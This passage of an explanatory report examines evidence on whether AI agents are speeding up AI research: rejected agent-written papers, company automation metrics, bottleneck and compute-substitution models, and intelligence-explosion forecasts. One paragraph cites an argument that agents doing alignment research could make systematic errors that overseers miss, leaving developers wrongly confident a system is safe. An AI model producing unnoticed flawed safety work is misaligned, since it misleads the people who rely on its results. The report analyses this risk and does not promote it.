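The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the software that ran them. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

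The reviewers nevertheless gave the papers two points and one point out of six, both clear rejections. They had several reasons:

- **Weak evidence.** The agents relied on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked data and gave little justification for their choices.
- **Conclusions that didn't follow.** After testing a few unsuccessful signals inside a model, one agent concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this a "huge leap".
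- **Little that was new.** One reviewer thought the work largely repeated earlier papers.
- **Poor writing.** Both reviewers had trouble telling the important findings from the details.

The agents had started well. Both reviewers said the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and each paper contained minor findings that interested them. The agents did worse after those hypotheses failed their first tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that such approaches don't work.

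The agents made narrower claims and added caveats, where a human researcher might have redesigned the experiments or started again. AI reviewers of their drafts raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It complained about hand-picked examples, as the human experts did, but it listed this alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

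If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a training reward. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but can't confirm it. Both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

More time would probably not have fixed the papers, since both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent. A different model did not help much either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. The agent found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. This time it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little of it for writing.

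Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team publicly doubt that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced the design. They released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others could check them. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody has yet published their results on this test. However, METR's finding that models could not design useful new AI tests is consistent with the results so far.

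Reviewers caught the errors in these papers, but that may not always be possible. Some research on how to make AI systems do what people intend involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other agents would notice, and that developers could then wrongly believe a system was safe.

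### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's evidence about AI's research judgement is more encouraging. The company collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

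Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so the 64% figure does not mean Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

How Claude would do in an ordinary session depends on how often researchers go wrong. If a share p of moments are of the first type, Claude's suggestion is better in about

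0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

of all cases. This is more than half only if p is above 68%. Researchers probably do not take a wrong turn at two out of every three steps, so they would still beat Claude more often than not. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments.

### What AI companies count

Outsiders can't run experiments inside AI companies, so they depend on what the companies choose to publish. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy and voluntary. Two of the most detailed accounts came out in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

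| Claim | What it means | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code (May 2026) | The share of lines in production code that company records attribute to Claude | Direct the work and review it |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (August 2026) | Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
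| OpenAI has a "research intern" (September 2026) | The system can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Set priorities, direct the work and judge the results |

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged at Anthropic before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer there now merges eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

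**Work that Claude leads.** The 26% is based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no use of AI) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it leads. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

The share at level 4 had been below 1% in February. The increase since then does not necessarily mean an equally large change in speed. If a researcher used to give Claude three instructions during a task and now gives one at the start, the task may move from level 3 to level 4 and count fully towards the increase, even if the researcher saves only a few minutes.

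The index records who does the work but not how long it takes, though Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The ratings are also partly a matter of opinion. Anthropic's own models assigned them using Slack messages and other internal documents, and Epoch AI calls its own first ratings "quite subjective". In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still reported the August figure.

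**The research intern.** OpenAI's system often needs help. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a one-line correction or a complete change of plan, so this figure doesn't show how much of the researcher's time each task took.

Anthropic reports a 76% success rate in May 2026 for sessions on its most open-ended coding problems, up from about 26% six months earlier. This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's result, because Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no corrections, while OpenAI's successes include tasks where people stepped in. Anthropic's "open-ended" problems also differ from the questions that Kirgis and colleagues set. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of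 training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Nobody knew the cause in advance, but it was easy to check whether a fix worked, because the crashes would stop.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a member of the research organisation worked. This figure measures time worked, so an agent that spends a night on a fruitless experiment raises it as much as one that spends the night solving a problem.

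OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six stages. Every category grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the text. A plan may need far fewer words than code, so that share probably understates planning's importance. Still, OpenAI says people set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

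Some of OpenAI's other records are harder to attribute to extra text. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding its advice sessions because few people came. The agents seem to have taken over a real part of the work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown as well.

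METR (2026) has criticised how Anthropic used evidence of this kind. It found that the company's February 2026 argument about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also found that Anthropic had paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

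### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were making research much faster, better AI systems should eventually arrive faster too. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, allows a rough check on the pace of progress across the industry. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as an "aggregate measure of model capability". According to Epoch AI's figures, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's reported trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. At double that trend, the top score would have risen by about 30 points over the same 13 months.

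Like a contest rating, the index has no natural unit, so a one-point gain may be harder to achieve in 2026 than in 2024. It also covers only what its benchmarks test. The steady trend makes a large acceleration before September 2026 unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect on the pace. Progress might have slowed without AI, and released models may not yet include research from the summer.

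OpenAI expects research overall to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggest. As AI takes over the easier tasks, the remaining ones take up more of researchers' time, and experiments still have to wait for computing power.

### Which results resemble contests

Anthropic's training-code task is very close to a heuristic contest, since the agent keeps revising its program to improve a score. The work on weak supervision and on faults in other models has the same form, but a training method, unlike a contest program, is useful only if it also works on other models. The methods from Chen and colleagues also worked on larger models, while the weak-supervision result carried over less well.

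The company records are closer to the studies of developer productivity. They cover real work on existing systems, with people directing and reviewing it. Most of them are counts of code or effort, which, like counts of pull requests, are weak evidence of the work's value.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues most resembles METR's study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written code. In both, the AI did competent technical work that often failed to satisfy the people who would have to rely on it. Neither study measured how much time a researcher or developer could have saved by starting from the AI's work.

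Claude Opus 4.8 produced both the methods that beat experienced researchers' ideas and the two rejected papers, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast, as it could when comparing contest winners with the tools in the 2025 developer trial. The presence of a score is a likely explanation, but other conditions differed too. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a new idea every half hour, share results and build on each other's code. They were also compared with ideas that people had developed in a day without feedback, which is an easier standard than papers that had taken their authors months.

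## Arguments about which side AI research resembles

People who have seen much the same evidence disagree about how far AI will speed up AI research. Four positions recur:

- Research is like a contest, because much of it has numerical targets and AI companies can train models to reach them.
- Research is like ordinary software work, because judgement, knowledge of the project and slow experiments take up most of the time.
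- The gap between contest results and productivity is only a delay, and productivity will catch up.
- Both comparisons mislead, because a company can reorganise its research around thousands of AI agents.

Few people make only one of these arguments. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues mainly that most AI research is work AI already does well, but it also expects companies to reorganise and admits that Claude's judgement still falls well short of people's.

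### Research as a series of scored problems

Progress toward some of the main goals of AI research can already be measured with a number, such as the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average improvement of about 2.5 times a year. Anyone with a new training method can run it and see whether it reduces the training time further.

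According to Anthropic, big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Anthropic thinks Claude excels at this routine, and that progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, are also impressed by how much of the work AI can take over. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Clark also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, so the two works are not independent. According to Dong's news report *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), one of the paper's arguments is that AI research is almost entirely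 digital, so code runs immediately and benchmarks give quick results, while chemists and biologists have to wait for physical processes.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that AI could become superb at the scored parts of research without the rest improving as quickly. Some of those parts have low ceilings. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, optimisation can at most double its speed. Other parts matter less as they improve. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost $50 million each. If AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million. Making that process free would save only another $500,000, so any further large saving has to come from the other process.

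They expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes little time and compute, as when engineers try to make a finished model run faster. Checking a new model design takes much more of both, because someone has to train a model with it. The published tests they cite show a similar divide. On optimisation problems, AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

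A company might therefore speed up progress on everything its benchmarks measure and still not get models that learn well in unfamiliar settings. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also say a narrow acceleration could lead to a broad one if a system trying to raise a benchmark score discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

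### Judgement and slow experiments

The argument that AI research resembles real-world software work starts from what people at AI companies still do. At Anthropic, for example, they choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and recognise when an approach has failed. If those decisions determine how fast a field advances, faster coding does little to speed it up.

Anthropic has two replies. The cautious one is that progress would speed up even if Claude never acquired good research judgement. People would spend most of their time setting directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person could steer far more research than before. The bolder reply is that AI may eventually learn judgement, as it learned to explain jokes. As evidence, Anthropic cites Claude's improvement at suggesting next steps in research sessions that had gone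 wrong.

Anthropic concedes that this may be mistaken, since larger models and more data might never produce the judgement of a great researcher, and progress would then require a new idea. It still considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended problems, has kept improving.

Naam criticizes time-horizon forecasts because benchmarks with automatic scoring leave out the messiest work, and that criticism applies here too. Anthropic's internal measures cover messier work than most benchmarks do, but they are less objective. Anthropic used another copy of Claude to judge which sessions had succeeded, and the claim that Claude's code is now about as good as people's is based on staff opinion, which Anthropic says is divided.

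Experts still disagreed when CSET brought a group together in July 2025. Some observers saw the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### The bottleneck formula

Both sides can be right about the tasks they describe and still disagree about the total effect, which depends on how much time each kind of task takes. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes this many times faster:

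1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Consider a project of 100 hours and an AI system that makes its part of the work ten times faster.

- If AI helps with 25 of the hours (p = 0.25), they shrink to 2.5. The project takes 77.5 hours, so it is 1.29 times as fast.
- If AI helps with 80 of the hours (p = 0.8), they shrink to 8. The project takes 28 hours, so it is about 3.6 times as fast.

The table shows what happens when the AI gets faster still.

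| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI's part 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29x | 1.33x | 1.33x |
| 80% | 3.6x | 4.8x | 5x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 16.8x | 20x |

Contest results are mostly evidence about s, the speed of AI on work that suits it, but the dispute is mainly about p, the share of work that AI speeds up. If setting directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes 20 times faster, but only five times faster if setting directions takes 20%. Anthropic gives no record of working hours to support its single-digit figure. The 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude led in August 2026 does not measure p either, because AI also speeds up tasks that people lead.

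The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, which they probably won't. A researcher who used to spend a week deciding which of ten ideas to test might now test all ten. Scored work then replaces some of the judgement, and p rises.

The slow part can also grow. In the second example, AI left 20 hours of work untouched. If people spend another 10 hours checking the AI's extra output, the project takes 38 hours instead of 28, and the speedup falls from 3.6x to 2.6x. Anthropic has seen signs of this. Human code review became a bottleneck there as the amount of code grew, and employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

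New kinds of work don't fit the formula. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes, like METR's "Cadillac tasks", didn't shorten any existing project.

The formula also leaves out quality, which could rise or fall. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. An AI that speeds up coding may therefore also prevent some serious mistakes. However, a fast experiment that leads to the wrong conclusion can waste more time than it saved, and the formula still counts it as a gain.

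### Whether productivity is only late

If AI keeps taking over more tasks, today's productivity results may be early measurements of an effect that will grow much larger. Fisher comes close to this view in *Why AI is accelerating, and why we have little time left*. Fisher notes that o3 ranked above 99.8% of competitive programmers in early 2025 and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spread rapidly among working engineers, and adds that AI now writes more than 80% of Fisher's own code.

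The 2025 trial shows a weakness in this argument. Experienced developers in the trial took 19% longer with AI, and one of the main models they used was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Fisher calls nearly mandatory for engineers. Engineers can adopt a tool quickly and let it write most of their code without getting more done.

The dates of the main results allow a rough test of the delay reading.

| Period | AI in contests | AI at work |
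|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About average on Codeforces | 56% less time to write a small web server |
| 2022–2023 | About average, then 85th percentile | 26% more pull requests at three companies |
| Early 2025 | 99.8th percentile | 19% more time for experts on their own projects |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | First in an AtCoder heuristic contest | 4% to 18% less time in METR's follow-up, both uncertain |
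| Early 2026 | First in three Codeforces rounds, by the developers' account | 24% more merged pull requests at Microsoft |

The largest productivity gains came first, from the weakest AI on the simplest task. If productivity depended only on contest skill and a fixed delay, they should have come last. The type of work clearly matters as well, so a fair test has to hold it roughly constant.

Comparisons of similar work fit the delay reading better. The developers who took part in both of METR's trials went from a slowdown to a probable speedup within about a year, although the two estimates are too uncertain to rule out no change. Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two generations of tools and found that releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and 20% with interactive agents. The larger gain with newer tools is consistent with a delay, but 20% is small for a period in which AI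 rose from the middle of the field to near the top in programming contests.

Anyone who defends this view has to say how long the delay should last, because a delay of unspecified length could explain any result. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so if the delay is two years, experts with good tools should be clearly faster by about April 2027, even on large old projects. A sound trial that found no speedup then would refute the two-year version.

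A more direct test would randomly assign developers to one of two models with very different contest ratings and give both groups time to practise. If the higher-rated model saved no more time, a lack of contest skill would not be what limits productivity. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to run a similar trial to measure how much extra capability adds to researchers' output. METR's study of maintainers gives a reason to doubt that the higher-rated model would always save more time. GPT-5 had a slightly longer time horizon than Claude Opus 4 when scored by tests, but a shorter one when scored by maintainers.

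AI companies should see any delayed gains first, because their staff use new models before the public and know them well. Anthropic found that its pace of progress had not doubled for any sustained period by September 2026, which is some evidence against a short delay.

### Laboratories organised around agents

In the randomized trials, people got an AI tool and otherwise worked much as before. A contest compares one AI system with individual people. Neither shows what a research company could do if it reorganized its work around a very large number of AI researchers.

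In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a company with more than 100,000 times as many researchers as a leading laboratory, all working day and night at over ten times human speed. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, suggests that fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest innovations. He compares having millions of AI copies to replacing a single family with the population of New York.

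Chan, Hinton and colleagues give the most detailed version of the argument. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced models. Once an AI system reaches the level of a top researcher, its developer can copy it instead of spending years training another person. They estimate that the chips one leading company already owns could run the equivalent of at least several million such researchers. When a better model arrives, every copy can switch to it at once, and the improved copies then build the next model.

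In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, Dean Ball wrote that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. That deadline has not passed. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working about three times as many hours as its research staff, so the growth had begun but was still well short of tenfold.

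Counting agents as extra employees probably exaggerates what they add. Copies of one model are likely to share its weaknesses. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues gave up too early on promising lines of research, and a thousand copies might all make the same mistake. More agents would also worsen the review bottleneck.

But organisations can adapt. Anthropic suggests that finding and removing bottlenecks may become a company's most important skill. The software company that set out to double its output adapted by relying more on AI review. A research company that did the same would need good evidence that its AI reviewers could recognise bad research.

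The agents would also need chips to operate and to run their experiments, so a company could have millions of agents waiting for computing time.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its products. The estimate shows how heavily AI research relies on experiments, but not whether it needs so many. More or better researchers might learn as much from fewer experiments by choosing them carefully, running them on smaller models and catching errors beforehand.

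Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A bakery can replace butter with margarine and still make cakes, so the elasticity between them is high. It can't replace ovens with extra bakers, so the elasticity between ovens and bakers is close to zero.

A standard formula shows how much depends on this number. Let L be the amount of research labour and E the computing power for experiments, and set both to 1 today. If the two inputs carry equal weight, research effort R is

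R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is zero, the elasticity is 1 and the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour if computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effect of the shortage of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | Sets a ceiling at 2x, however much labour is added |
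| 1 | 32x | No ceiling, but each doubling of labour adds only 41% |
| 2 | 266x | Labour makes up for most of the shortage |

The same army of AI researchers could therefore double research effort or multiply it by more than 200.

One argument for a low elasticity is that many improvements only work on very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who found that better methods cut the computing power needed for initial training by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If researchers have to test an idea at full size to see its value, they can't make up for a lack of chips with cleverness. In the extreme case, better algorithms don't help at all until the company has enough computing power to use them.

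Even at an elasticity of 1, limited computing power could stop the feedback loop from speeding up. A forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives computing power a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third. With those weights and fixed computing power, 1,000 times as much labour raises research effort only tenfold. The return to labour is a third of what it would be if computing power had grown too.

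That matters because of what economists call the return to research, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because each doubling leads to more than one further doubling, and gradually slows when r is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's growth figures imply an r of a little under 1, and dividing that by three gives about 0.3.

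Those who expect labour to replace computing power can reasonably reply that the link between algorithmic progress and large models may be partly a matter of choice. Companies could afford larger training runs every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work well on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of computing power might change what researchers look for. It is also unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

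Direct measurement hasn't settled the question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

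The world's stock of AI chips is also growing, about 3.3-fold a year according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. Better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. But new chips need data centres and electricity, and local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI companies could learn more by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would add 10% and doubling both would add 100%, neither input can easily replace the other.

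### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combine these disagreements into one calculation. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on three links:

1. Better algorithms make AI more capable. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
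2. More capable AI adds to research effort, by an unknown percentage for each point on the index.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

When r is 1, a doubling of efficiency has to double research effort to cause another doubling. Doubling efficiency adds only 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

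Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's staff survey to estimate how close AI is to that threshold. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave researchers no uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift by the end, research effort grew by about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the acceleration dies out.

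The 9% is probably too high, because staff likely overestimated their uplift and because the survey covers only people's output, while research also needs computing power.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect may have grown. If the whole fourfold uplift came during the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19%, above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold, which would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to roughly 7%. A fourfold uplift would then be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, while an uplift of 2.5x, Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and don't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

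Chan, Hinton and colleagues sound much more alarmed, but they mostly address a different question, which is what would happen once AI could do all of AI research. In Dong's account, they use studies of three areas of AI research that put r between about 1.2 and 1.9. If those returns lasted, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

The two papers can therefore both be right, because AI may be too weak to sustain an acceleration now but strong enough once it can do the whole job. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that Chan, Hinton and colleagues do not think the explosion has begun but believe the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point.

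Their forecast depends heavily on computing power. If a shortage of chips cut returns by two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6, and full automation would give research a large boost that then faded. The forecasters accept that something like this could happen. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they name hardware limits, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns as reasons an intelligence explosion might stall or never start.

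Training time is another obstacle. Exame reports that training a large model takes three months or more, so a company can't fit a year's progress into five weeks by training a series of new models in the usual way. It would have to shorten the training, improve existing models without retraining them from scratch, or make much more progress with each new model.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought, shows why this matters for the most extreme forecasts. If every generation of AI takes three months to build and is twice as capable as the last, capability grows 16-fold each year but never becomes infinite. To become infinite in a finite time, the time per generation has to shrink rapidly towards zero. If it halved each time, from three months to six weeks to three weeks, an endless series of generations would fit into six months. Training runs and experiments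 can't keep getting shorter forever, so growth would have to level off at some point, although AI could become far more capable before it did.
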